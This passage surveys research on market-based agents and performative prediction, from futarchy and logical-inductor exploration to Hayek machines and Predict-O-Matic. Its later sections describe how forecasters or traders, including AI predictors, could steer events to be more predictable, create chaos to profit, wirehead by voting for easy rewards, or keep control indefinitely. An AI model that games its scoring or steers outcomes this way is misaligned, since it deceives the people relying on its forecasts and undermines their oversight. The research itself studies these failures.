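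*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that a market can produce the bias without any outside news. Its main example is a proposal for a giant bronze bull in Times Square, a waste of money that traders expect to win approval mainly when the economy is strong. Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that welfare is 50 points higher in good times, and that the statue lowers it by 10 points either way. If approval has an 80% chance in good times and a 20% chance in bad times, then the probability of good times is 80% given approval and 20% given rejection. This difference makes expected welfare 30 points higher given approval, or 20 points higher after subtracting the statue's harm, so the market approves the statue even though building it lowers welfare.

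Hanson seems to have the stronger argument about last-minute bets. If prices determine the decision and traders can see those prices, approval gives them no further news about the economy. The bull example depends on traders having to commit while they are still unsure what others know. In a logical inductor, a trader's orders can depend on the same day's prices, and the agent's choice follows from those prices, so this bias should be less of a problem.

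The five-and-ten problem remains, because it doesn't depend on news arriving between the price and the decision. The agent would still take the 5 even if insiders could trade freely. One of Dynomight's critics doubted that the coin example would lead a market to the wrong choice, but suspected that a sufficiently rich manipulator could, because bets on the better option would never settle and its backers could never win the manipulator's money. Random decisions are the only one of Hanson's remedies that addresses this problem.

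### Forced exploration

Random decisions of this kind are called exploration. The agent has to carry them out, since it isn't enough for the market to give every option some probability. One commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested adding traders to keep the probability of each option above some minimum. The reply was that the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10.

Suppose that each day, with probability e, the agent explores by taking the option it would otherwise reject. A trader with $1 million sells shares in that option for $1 each, and each share pays $10 if the agent takes it. The trader loses $9 a share on exploration days and nothing on other days. Its expected loss is therefore 9e dollars per share per day, which is zero without exploration and 9 cents if e is 1%.

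Exploration is enough to ruin the rich trader. If informed traders start with $100 between them and stake everything each day, the first exploration turns their $100 into $1,000, the second makes it $10,000, and the fourth makes it $1 million, leaving the rich trader with $100. At a rate of 1%, four explorations take 400 days on average. The agent then takes the 10 almost every day, as Garrabrant says it will. Multiplying the payments on exploration days, as in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, would not speed this up if every trader must be able to cover its losses, because with payments 100 times as large, each trader can afford only a hundredth as many shares.

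The agent must keep exploring even after it has learned which option is better. In this example it loses $5 on one day in 100, or 5 cents a day on average. If the rejected option cost $1 million each time, the average loss would be $10,000 a day. The agent could explore less often over time, for example with probability 1/n on day n. It would still explore infinitely many times, and its average daily loss would approach zero. But this doesn't help if a single exploration can be fatal.

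In markets with human traders, the effect of randomising also depends on which bets count. If a government decided 5% of all proposals by coin flip and counted every bet on the chosen course, the bronze bull's margin would fall only from 20 points to 18.5. Removing the margin would take coin flips on two-thirds of proposals. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* instead suggests rolling two dice and deciding the policy by coin flip only if both show a one. Traders would bet on what happens in that case, and officials would look only at those prices.

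*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that settling a few markets at random makes manipulation cheap for anyone with a stake in the decision. In its example, a contractor bids for a government contract when a coin flip settles 1% of markets and officials follow the highest price in 80% of the other cases. The contractor's bets stand only 0.5% of the time but win it the contract 79.2% of the time, so it could lose about 158 times the contract's value whenever they stood and still break even. Anyone betting against it would have to tie up similar sums for a rare chance of profit, though they would need less money if the same dollar could back bets in many markets of which only one would settle. A purely predictive trader has no contract to win, so this objection applies to it only if the agent's choice affects its other bets.

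Garrabrant's deeper worry is that an option taken at random may have different results from the same option taken on purpose. For example, an agent might take either $5 or $10 each day and also receive a bonus of $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it will take the $5. If it reliably takes the $5, it gets about $105 a day, and if it reliably takes the $10, it gets about $10. But the market cannot predict individual explorations, so the bonus on a given day is the same whichever option the agent explores, and exploring the $10 always appears to pay $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10, the market comes to predict this, and the bonus disappears.

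This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when someone has already predicted the choice. Philosophers disagree about the right answer. Those who think an agent should consider only what its act causes would say that taking the 10 is correct on any given day. But the agent doesn't learn from exploration what a settled habit of taking the 5 would bring.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Garrabrant considers an agent whose opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate it. The agent's random defections pay off because the opponent cannot predict them, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to predict that the agent will defect, and defects too.

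### Training traders to predict counterfactuals

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes a different remedy, in which each trader receives a possible action as an input. The trader returns one set of orders for taking the 5 and another for taking the 10. The market then calculates separate prices for each action, and the agent takes the action whose prices imply the highest expected utility. Afterwards, the market evaluates each trader by the orders it gave for the action the agent took.

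This gives the agent a full set of forecasts for every option, even one it is certain not to take. An ordinary conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. The traders can also learn from all of the agent's past actions, so a trader that has forecast well on many different actions will have more influence over the forecasts for a new one.

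But a trader could forecast $5 if the agent takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. If this trader is rich enough, the agent takes the $5 every day, so the market only ever tests the first forecast, which is correct. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the scheme probably still suffers from spurious counterfactuals and offers it as a baseline. It would help if most of the money belonged to traders that apply one general rule to every action. Their accuracy about the $5 would then be some evidence that they are right about the $10, but paying traders only for accuracy does not ensure that such traders hold most of the money.

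Chen and colleagues found one arrangement that needs no random choices. The decision maker asks a single expert for a recommendation instead of forecasts, and sets the payments so that the expert profits most by recommending what the decision maker would prefer. This works for a broad class of preferences, including for the highest expected value. The theory of bounded inductive rationality similarly judges components by whether they deliver the results they promise. Neither the expert nor these components are purely predictive.

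## The view that components must be paid for results

A trader can stay wrong forever about an action the system never takes, because its bets on that action never settle. One solution is to sell components the right to choose instead of asking them to forecast every option. The highest bidder decides what the system does, pays its bid, and keeps whatever the choice earns. Its income then depends on how good the outcome is, so it is no longer a pure predictor. On this view, a market becomes an agent when its components bid for the right to act and are paid for the results.

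### Promises and tests

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the most precise version of this idea. Its agent faces a series of decisions. In each, it chooses one option from a finite set and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

Unusually, the theory assigns no reward to options the agent did not take. Most researchers who study "bandit" problems, the standard mathematical model of learning by trial and error, assume that every option has a definite reward whether or not anyone takes it, and they judge an agent by how much reward it missed. Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption partly because rewards can depend on the choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that takes the first option misses a reward of 1, but if it switched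 to the second option to get that reward, it would receive 0 instead of 0.5.

The agent's components are hypotheses, programs that recommend an option in each decision and promise a reward for taking it. The agent also states its own estimate of the reward it is about to get. It must meet two conditions to count as rational.

The first condition is that the agent must not overestimate on average. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward, then the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far must be at most zero, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The second condition concerns hypotheses that keep promising more than the agent's estimate. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if it tests the hypothesis, by taking the options it recommends, and the hypothesis's record falls without limit. The record is the sum of reward minus promise over those tests.

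Neither condition is enough alone. An agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, whatever it chooses, and can avoid having to test any hypothesis by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can promise more. But an agent that meets both conditions must do well. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6, and a simple program can identify it. If a hypothesis recommends this option and promises 0.6, the reward always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least 0.6. Since the agent must not overestimate on average, its rewards must also average at least 0.6.

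The same reasoning applies to options with unpredictable payoffs. If an option pays the value of a remote binary digit of π, and the agent cannot predict such digits better than chance, the agent learns to value that option at 0.5. It then chooses the digit over a sure 0.4 but not over a sure 0.6.

### Three rounds of an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in every round.

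1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, whether or not it won.

For example, suppose there are three hypotheses in the five-and-ten problem. (The theory would rescale the $5 and $10 to lie between 0 and 1.) Modest recommends taking the $5, promises $5 and has $20. Boaster also recommends taking the $5, but promises $9 and has $9. Newcomer recommends taking the $10, promises $10 and has $3. Each receives an allowance of $3 after the first round, $1.50 after the second and $1 after the third.

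| Round | Modest bids | Boaster bids | Newcomer bids | Agent takes | Result for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $9 | $3 | the 5 | Boaster pays $9 and gets $5 |
| 2 | $5 | $8 | $6 | the 5 | Boaster pays $8 and gets $5 |
| 3 | $5 | $6.50 | $7.50 | the 10 | Newcomer pays $7.50 and gets $10 |

Boaster loses money each time it wins, so its bids fall. Meanwhile, Newcomer's allowance gives it enough money for a test. After the third round, Newcomer has $11, enough to bid the full $10, and it wins every round after that. The agent overestimates by $4 and $3 in the first two rounds and underestimates by $2.50 in the third. Its estimates are exact from the fourth round on.

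The allowance must be large enough to pay for tests but too small to support bad promises indefinitely. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The payments to any single hypothesis add up to infinity, because the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so even a hypothesis that has lost everything can eventually afford another test. But the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero. The agent's total overestimation can never exceed the total allowance, because no hypothesis can spend money it doesn't have. Over the first million rounds, the allowances total at most about 24, where 1 is the largest possible reward in a single round, so the agent overestimates by no more than about 0.00002 per round on average.

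### Why a veto now costs money

In an ordinary prediction market, a rich trader could keep the agent away from the 10 by betting that it would yield nothing. The auction has no such bet, and a hypothesis that recommends the 10 but promises $0 never wins. A hypothesis can keep Newcomer from being tested only by outbidding it, and then it has to take control and accept the results. If a hypothesis with $1 million recommended the 5 and won every round with a bid of $10, it would lose $5 a round and run out of money after about 200,000 rounds. That is a long delay, but the rich trader in the prediction market would never run out. Oesterheld and colleagues can also start every hypothesis with no money, so that none has a large sum to spend on blocking others.

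The agent still has to explore. It uses the auction instead of coin flips to decide which hypotheses to test. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer this because they don't want a theory of rational choice to require a source of randomness that the environment cannot predict. But a hypothesis that predicts a large reward for driving off a ledge will be tested as soon as it can afford the test. The theory is also myopic, since the agent is meant to maximise the reward of the present decision and ignore the effect on later ones. Its guarantees concern long-run averages, so they don't protect against a single test that destroys the agent.

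Holding tests by auction helps with Garrabrant's worry that an agent learns the wrong lesson from random choices. In the example where the agent gets a bonus for being expected to take the 5, a predictor that can work out the auction in advance will also foresee the tests. The agent then gets $105 every time it takes the 5, so it learns to take it. Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Newcomb's problem itself. They also prove that two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation isn't guaranteed, because the agents can settle close to any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone.

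The agent needs somewhat more computing power than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test that promise. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the extra computing time can be small. A bigger limitation is that the agent's only belief is an estimate of its next reward. It is an open question whether the auction can be changed to give the kind of consistency that a logical inductor's prices have.

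### Paying the previous actor

The auction rewards a hypothesis for immediate results, but in many tasks only the last of many steps earns a reward. An older line of work handles this by making each component pay the one that acted before it.

Holland (1985) called this method the bucket brigade. He designed it for collections of rules that post messages in response to certain other messages. Rules compete to post, and each bids a fraction of its "strength", such as an eighth. The winner's strength falls by the amount of its bid, which goes to the rules whose messages it responded to. A rule with a strength of 80 might bid 10, and if it won after responding to messages from two rules, each of those rules would gain 5. Holland compared each rule to a middleman, who pays suppliers and earns the money back from customers.

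These systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, attributed this to unclear ownership. Many rules were active at once and shared the reward, so a rule could profit from being active at the right moment even if it had made the result worse.

Eric Baum's alternative, the Hayek machine, sells the whole world to one program at a time. Each program computes the state its actions would lead to from the current one and bids its estimate of that state's value, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, carries out its actions, and collects any reward plus the next winner's bid. Suppose three programs act in turn, bidding $3, $5 and $9, and the last one earns a reward of $10. The first gains $2, the second gains $4 and the third gains $1. The first two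 make a profit without receiving any reward because each left the world in a state that another program would pay more for.

Profitable programs create mutated copies of themselves and take a share of the copies' profits. The machine removes programs whose wealth falls below their starting capital. According to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), the prices come to estimate future reward, determine which program acts next, and keep out newcomers that do no better than their direct competitors.

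Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template, and the machine has to rebuild it on the second stack by moving one block at a time among the other three. It earns a reward only if it declares the puzzle finished when the copy is correct. People find this easy, but the number of possible arrangements grows so fast with the number of blocks that learning programs of the time could handle at most eight. The best run of the Hayek machine solved almost 90% of puzzles with a 200-block template, using hundreds of programs in sequence. Three kinds of program had evolved. Some cleared wrong blocks away, about a thousand tried different ways of adding correct ones, and a few declared the puzzle finished.

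The experimenters helped the machine in that run by supplying a function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the machine solved puzzles of about 50 blocks. It did less well on other puzzles. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, apparently because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. On Rush Hour, a game in which players slide cars around to free one of them, it solved at most nine of the 40 puzzles in any single run, and 15 different puzzles across all runs.

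### Second prices and cloned components

Baum had no proof that selfish bidding would lead to the best overall behaviour. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) supplied part of a proof in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* by changing the auction to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an action is worth 0.8 to a component and the next bid is 0.6, the component pays 0.6 whether it bids 0.7 or 0.8, so it has no reason to understate the value.

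The value of acting is the immediate reward plus the next winner's bid, with later payments discounted slightly. Chang and colleagues prove that if every component bids the true long-run value of its action, no component can gain by changing its bid. The component with the best action then always bids highest, so the whole system behaves optimally.

But there are also bad arrangements in which no component has reason to change its bid. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2, but the first component bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays the second's bid of 0, and gains 1. The second could win only by paying 100 for something worth 2, so the worse action wins every time. As in the prediction market, a component can veto a better action for free. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, winners pay their own bids, so the first component would have to pay 100.

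Chang and colleagues address this by giving every component a clone that performs the same action. If both copies bid 100, the winner pays 100 for an action worth 1, and learning pushes the bids down. Clones also solve a second problem. If the new winner pays only the second-highest bid but the previous actor receives the highest, the market creates the difference as new money, which can inflate earlier bids into a bubble. With clones, the top two bids should be about equal, so the difference should be small.

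The experiments support the design on small tasks. In one, four actions paid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the cloned components learned to bid closest to those values. In another, the system had to cross a row of six positions within 20 steps to earn 0.8 at the far end. Versions without clones failed to find the best policy, and the fastest learner combined clones with payments that conserved money. In a third task, components shifted and rotated images of handwritten digits until a fixed program could read them. The average score was 0.933 out of 1. When the experimenters switched which of two goals paid a reward, the cloned system also adapted faster than a single learner with the same skills.

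The proof shows only that a good arrangement exists. Chang and colleagues leave open whether and how components would learn to reach it.

### Later markets

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, consider such markets neglected and promising. They point out that the Hayek machine and its successors sell the whole state of the world at every step, so every bidder must value all of it. They propose dividing the world into goods, such as a quantity of iron ore, so that each component has to value only the goods it uses. This is closer to a real economy, but finding prices for many goods at once is often computationally intractable, and their design assumes a method for doing it.

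They also explain why neural networks overtook markets in practice. Training a neural network follows gradients, which show how to change each part to reduce the error, while a market tries out components more or less blindly and has to store many that turn out useless. Forty years after the bucket brigade, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say the most pressing need is precise theorems about when these markets converge and how well they perform. They suggest extending the testing condition of bounded inductive rationality to cover these markets.

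They also suggest using language models as the components, which reduces the blind search because a language model can propose sensible revisions. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built such a market in *Economy of Minds*. Every component is the same language model with a different prompt, a fixed bid and a sum of money. Each winner pays the previous winner, as in the Hayek machine. The system copies rich components with small changes and replaces bankrupt ones with corrected versions. It also sets each newcomer's bid just above the highest rival bid in the first auction the newcomer can enter, which guarantees the newcomer one test. But the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues requires that a hypothesis keep getting tests if it keeps promising more than the agent's estimate.

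On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Qi and colleagues started with components that could write only short answers. The market's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, compared with 51.9% for the same model working alone without that restriction. The market's average over runs was 43.9%, well above its starting point but below the single model.

### Ngo's market with bets, bids and votes

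In all these systems, someone outside the market decides what earns a reward. Richard Ngo, who also proposed belief webs, has sketched a toy model in which the traders also decide this. It combines a prediction market, an auction for actions and an election over values, and the same traders can take part in all three. They earn money by predicting future sensory experiences correctly, and by taking actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend it on bids to control the agent for a number of steps, on votes about what should earn reward, and on the computation they use. Traders that do similar computations can save money by merging.

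In Ngo's model, a trader that understands the world well becomes rich from its predictions and can then buy control or votes. Ngo expects such traders to vote for values expressed in the concepts they already use for predicting and acting, since using a second set of concepts would take more resources. Ngo calls the model messy, credits most of its ideas to others, especially Garrabrant and Demski, and has not worked out how traders would merge.

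One commenter objected that a trader that can both act and bet would do best by creating chaos that only it can predict. Suppose the trader wins control of a robot's arm and moves the arm left or right according to a secret pattern. Everyone else can only guess each movement, so the market prices "left" at 50 cents. The trader buys the correct side every time and makes 50 cents on each share. If it can buy 30 shares while it has control, it makes $15. A rival that could use the arm to earn $10 would bid at most $10 for control, so the trader can outbid it and still make a profit.

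The scheme works only while other traders keep taking the losing side. Traders that lose money on the arm's movements will run out of it, and those that stop betting on them will survive, so the profits should disappear. A trader that worked out the pattern would also compete them away. Chaos would therefore be only a temporary source of income if the set of traders were fixed, but the model keeps adding new ones, and each may lose money in the same way. Keeping separate budgets for betting and acting would remove the incentive, but it would also cut the link between accuracy and control, which is much of the model's purpose. The auction of Oesterheld and colleagues avoids the problem because hypotheses cannot place side bets on what they do.

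A second objection is that a rich trader could vote for rewards that are easy for it to earn, then use the earnings to stay rich. This is a form of wireheading, which means raising one's reward signal directly without achieving what the reward was for. Ngo has three replies.

- Easy rewards attract competition. If anyone can earn $10 by raising the arm, traders will bid almost $10 for the chance, which leaves hardly any profit. The rich trader would have to reward something that only it can do, which is harder to arrange.
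- Votes could become more expensive the more of them a trader buys. Under quadratic voting, for example, ten votes cost 100 times as much as one.
- Other traders can still earn money from predictions. The rich trader might try to prevent this by keeping the agent in a dark room where nothing happens and there is nothing hard to predict, but most other traders would vote to give that outcome a low reward.

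The commenter was not convinced by the first reply. A trader that already has most of the money doesn't need a profit. It can choose a task that everyone does perfectly, keep outbidding the others at the break-even price, and remain in charge forever. This resembles the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem, which stays in control by never losing money. In Ngo's model the trader would at least have to pay for its votes and computation, so its wealth should shrink unless it has other income, at a rate that depends on costs the model does not specify. The commenter thought the only real solutions were forced exploration or giving money to traders at random.

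Ngo thinks a model of agents should allow for this kind of failure, because it happens to people. Someone who joins a cult may then look only for evidence that the cult is right. Ngo wants to choose settings that make such failures unlikely. That is a reasonable aim for a description of human minds, but it means the model doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour the way Oesterheld and colleagues' theory does.

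### What the payment rule contributes

The payment rule resembles a bet. A winning hypothesis gains the reward minus its bid, the same amount it would gain by buying, at that price, a share that pays out the reward. A prediction market could trade such shares too, and its traders would still be pure predictors, because they could sell shares as easily as buy them and so profit from bad outcomes. In the auction, a component can only buy, so it can't profit when its own choice turns out worse than it promised.

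The payment rule itself does not favour better outcomes either. A hypothesis that accurately promises $5 and one that accurately promises $10 both break even when they win. The agent takes the $10 because the auction gives control to the highest bidder. Payment for results matters because hypotheses that make false promises lose money, so the highest bid eventually comes from one that can deliver what it promises.

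Experiments with the Hayek machine suggest that both parts are necessary. When Baum and Durdanovic kept the payments but chose each winner by a lottery weighted by the bids, the machine never solved puzzles of more than six blocks. When they kept the highest-bidder rule but let money enter the system in other ways, the programs evolved to collect that money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. Qi and colleagues found that the auction mattered less. On a set of financial research questions, removing it lowered average accuracy from 52.5% to 48.0%, while removing the corrected replacements for bankrupt components lowered it to 26.0%. Their components are capable language models, so choosing the wrong one to act may do less damage than it does among random pieces of code.

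With both parts in place, the system passes the test of changed consequences. If someone emptied the $10 envelope after the third round of the example, Newcomer would pay $10, get nothing back and be left with about $2 after its allowance. Boaster would win the next auction, and the agent would go back to taking the $5, without any change to the three programs. Newcomer on its own would fail the test, because it would still recommend the $10.

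The payments therefore make the market sensitive to consequences, and the auction makes it tend towards high rewards. Neither property comes from clever components. But the payment rule cannot determine what counts as a reward. In the systems researchers have built, the designer decides that, just as the utility function in FixDT comes from outside the market's prices.

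## The view that predictors may steer events without being built to

Some researchers worry that a forecaster could steer events even if no designer gave it a goal. Forecasts can change what happens, and some events are easier to forecast than others. Selecting a system purely for accuracy might therefore favour one whose forecasts make the world more predictable.

Demski explored this worry in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). The Predict-O-Matic is a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy, but so many people consult it that stocks rise when it predicts a rise. Demski considers how such a system might lock in self-fulfilling prophecies, and how people might cause chaos to profit from having predicted it.

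Demski has since argued that we lack a good notion of a "purely epistemic" system, meaning one that only describes the world. One suggestion is to define it as a system that learns only from whether its statements turn out to be true, as a logical inductor does. Demski objects that this restricts the feedback but not what the system learns from it, so the system could still learn to use its predictions as actions. To prevent this, the learning process would have to ignore the effects of the predictions.

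### When the honest forecast scores worst

Suppose a well-known critic forecasts whether a festival will sell out, and a confident forecast makes people hurry to buy tickets. If the critic gives a probability of p, the festival sells out with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The critic's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the festival sells out and 0 if it doesn't.

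The only accurate forecast is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The penalty for that forecast is 0.25 whether or not the festival sells out. If the critic forecasts 0% instead, the festival has a 10% chance of selling out. The penalty is 1 if it sells out and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is only 0.1. A forecast of 100% has the same expected penalty.

The expected penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the real probability q, plus q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is.

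| Forecast | Real probability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.0036 | 0.1924 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The critic gains much more from making the event predictable than it loses by being slightly wrong. Its expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which is highest at the honest forecast, p = 0.5.

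The squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that no such rule guarantees honesty when forecasts affect the event. They use a response function, which gives the probability of the event after each possible forecast. A fixed point is a forecast that equals the probability it produces. For every strictly proper rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function whose only fixed point is that probability but under which some other forecast scores better. They also prove that, under mild conditions, if a smooth response function is drawn at random, the chance that the best forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is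 zero.

A small change to the example shows why. Suppose the real probability is 0.06 + 0.8p, so that the only accurate forecast is 30%. If the critic forecasts 29%, the real probability falls to 29.2%. The error of 0.2 percentage points adds 0.000004 to the penalty, but the event is also more predictable, which lowers the penalty by about 0.0033. A critic at a fixed point can usually lower its penalty this way, because a small change in the forecast affects the event while adding very little inaccuracy.

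The forecast that scores best can be both false and harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose forecasts of a bank run affect whether readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under the squared-error rule, a forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely, so its expected penalty is only 0.054. The newspaper would therefore score best by forecasting a run with certainty, even though it could have accurately forecast 10%.

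### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on how much the forecast influences the outcome. With two possible outcomes and the squared-error rule, the best-scoring forecast differs from the real probability by at most the steepest slope of the response function multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. Even modest influence can matter. If the festival sells out with probability 0.1 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, the accurate forecast is 12.5%, but the best-scoring one is 0%, which is ten percentage points below the resulting probability of 10%.

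Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes and random linear response functions. Across 948 runs, the average distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10. These simulations are too simple to show how much influence real forecasters have.

Choosing a different scoring rule helps only in simple cases. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But its stakes must vary enormously, with perhaps millions of dollars at risk for forecasts near two-thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one-half. If several forecasts would be accurate, such a rule still favours the highest or lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecaster's influence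 is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it.

### What changes in a market

A market divides this influence among many traders. In a simple model by Oesterheld and colleagues, each trader submits a forecast and is scored on it, while the public sees the average forecast, weighted by the traders' money. A trader with little money can hardly move the average, so it scores best by forecasting the real probability. If all traders are small, the market settles close to a fixed point.

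Suppose the festival's response is again 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is now the market's forecast. If everyone else forecasts 50%, a trader gains by exaggerating only if it has more than 62.5% of the money. Now suppose one trader has 90% of the money and forecasts 100%, while many tiny traders share the rest and correctly forecast 89%. The large trader can't do better by changing its forecast. The market's forecast is about 99%, which is less accurate than the tiny traders' forecast.

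But the small traders score better than the large one, with an expected penalty of about 0.097 compared with 0.109. Both benefit from the event being more predictable, but only the large trader's score suffers from the exaggeration. If money goes to whoever scores best, the large trader's share will shrink until steering no longer improves its score.

This cost is easier to see when traders buy and sell shares. To hold the price at 99 cents, the large trader would have to buy shares worth 89 cents, losing about 10 cents on each. A predictable event is not profitable in itself, because a share that costs 90 cents and pays $1 nine times in ten earns nothing on average. Traders profit from gaps between prices and outcomes, and those gaps close at a fixed point. In a logical inductor, the market itself pays out almost no money, so a trader that steers through prices alone would usually lose money.

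There are two ways round this. A trader could buy shares cheaply and push the price up later, though others would have to keep selling to it at the low price. Or someone could subsidise the market, as many prediction markets do through an automated market maker that pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. A trader who moves the festival forecast from 50% to 100% cuts the expected penalty from 0.25 to 0.1. The market maker pays the difference of 0.15, although the original forecast would have been perfectly accurate if the trader had left it alone.

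Competition between forecasters can remove much of this incentive if payments depend only on relative scores. For example, if two equally influential critics agree that whoever scores worse pays the other, the penalty for unpredictability cancels out because it is the same for both. If both start at 50% and one moves to 100%, the average forecast is 75% and the festival sells out 70% of the time. The critic who moved is wrong by 30 points and the other by 20, so exaggerating loses money.

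### Traders who can act on the event

A trader may also influence an event directly. A referee can bet on a match they officiate, and a software engineer can bet on a release date and then delay the release. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) analyses a small model of this problem.

Two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a private signal of 0 or 1. They trade in turn on the average of two votes, then cast those votes themselves. Bob might not get to trade, in which case he votes according to his signal. An automated market maker starts the price at 50% and pays traders for moving it closer to the result.

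If Bob is likely to trade, the two players collude without communicating. Under the squared-error rule, Alice might move the price from 50% to 25%. Bob then moves it to 0%, and both vote 0. Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625, so she gets three-quarters of the profit. She stops at 25% because going further would give Bob a reason to vote against her. If she moved the price to 10%, he would earn only 0.01 by moving it to 0% and voting 0, but 0.16 by moving it back to 50% and voting 1.

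The final price in this case is exactly right, but it contains no information about Bob's signal. Someone who checked only the market's accuracy would find no fault.

If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict his honest vote. The price she sets then equals her real expectation of the outcome, and if the players' signals are related, observers can work out her signal from the price. But this requires Bob to stay out of the market most of the time. If Alice thinks there is a 25% chance that his signal is 0, the probability that he stays out must be above 95%.

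Chakraborty and Das prove these results for two players and expect the incentive to be weak when each person has only a small effect on the outcome. Their model applies to a market of programs only if some traders can act by means other than prices, like the trader in Ngo's model that bets on a robot's arm while controlling it.

### Whether a predictor must see itself as a cause

So far, the forecaster's model of the world has included how the world responds to its forecasts. John_Maxwell (2019) argues in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that a predictor's model would not include this by default. Machine-learning systems process data about themselves like any other data. The model might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but nothing would mark that machine as the predictor itself. John_Maxwell calls such a system a dualist, after the view that mind and world are separate.

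If the dualist tried to predict its own next prediction in full detail, it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. It would need to fall back on a rough model, such as "this machine is usually right". John_Maxwell's analogy is a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realises that it will make investors sell, and looks for a forecast that will still be true once people have read it. A system that simply maps data to predictions doesn't take this extra step.

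Two commenters objected. Evan Hubinger argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a predictor that needs a model of itself could save space by reusing its own prediction machinery instead of storing a second copy. It would then no longer treat itself as just another object. John_Maxwell replied that sharing machinery doesn't imply any awareness of being the thing modelled. Bunthut pointed out that even a rough self-model can be enough for a predictor to steer events. Suppose the box on your desk is a predictor, and it believes that the box on your desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. It can work out what such a box would say, and saying it makes the belief correct.

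Lukas Finnveden traced much of the disagreement to the training data. If the outcomes are already fixed, as with historical records, no prediction can change them, so training does not favour steering. If the system makes live forecasts and learns from what happens next, training can favour models that take their own influence into account. John_Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and was not the design the post discussed.

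Training on live data does not always produce steering either. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, shows that the result depends on how the system learns. Suppose the festival critic starts at 90% and keeps replacing the forecast with the observed frequency. The forecasts go from 90% to 82%, 76% and 70%, and eventually approach 50%, because each correction ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome. But if the critic tries many different forecasts under the same penalty rule and keeps those with the lowest penalties, it ends up at 0% or 100%.

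Trial and error can also occur when engineers choose between learning methods. If they compare the methods by total penalty over a long run of live forecasts, they may select one that steers events, even if they intended to select for accuracy. *Partial Agency* points out that reinforcement learning can coordinate its outputs at different times to improve the overall result, while supervised learning, which fits predictions to known answers, cannot. Supervised learning therefore misses some gains in accuracy, which is desirable if its purpose is to make beliefs match the world rather than make the world match beliefs. *Partial Agency* adds that this is not a direct argument against the emergence of an "inner optimizer", a part of the trained system that pursues its own goal.

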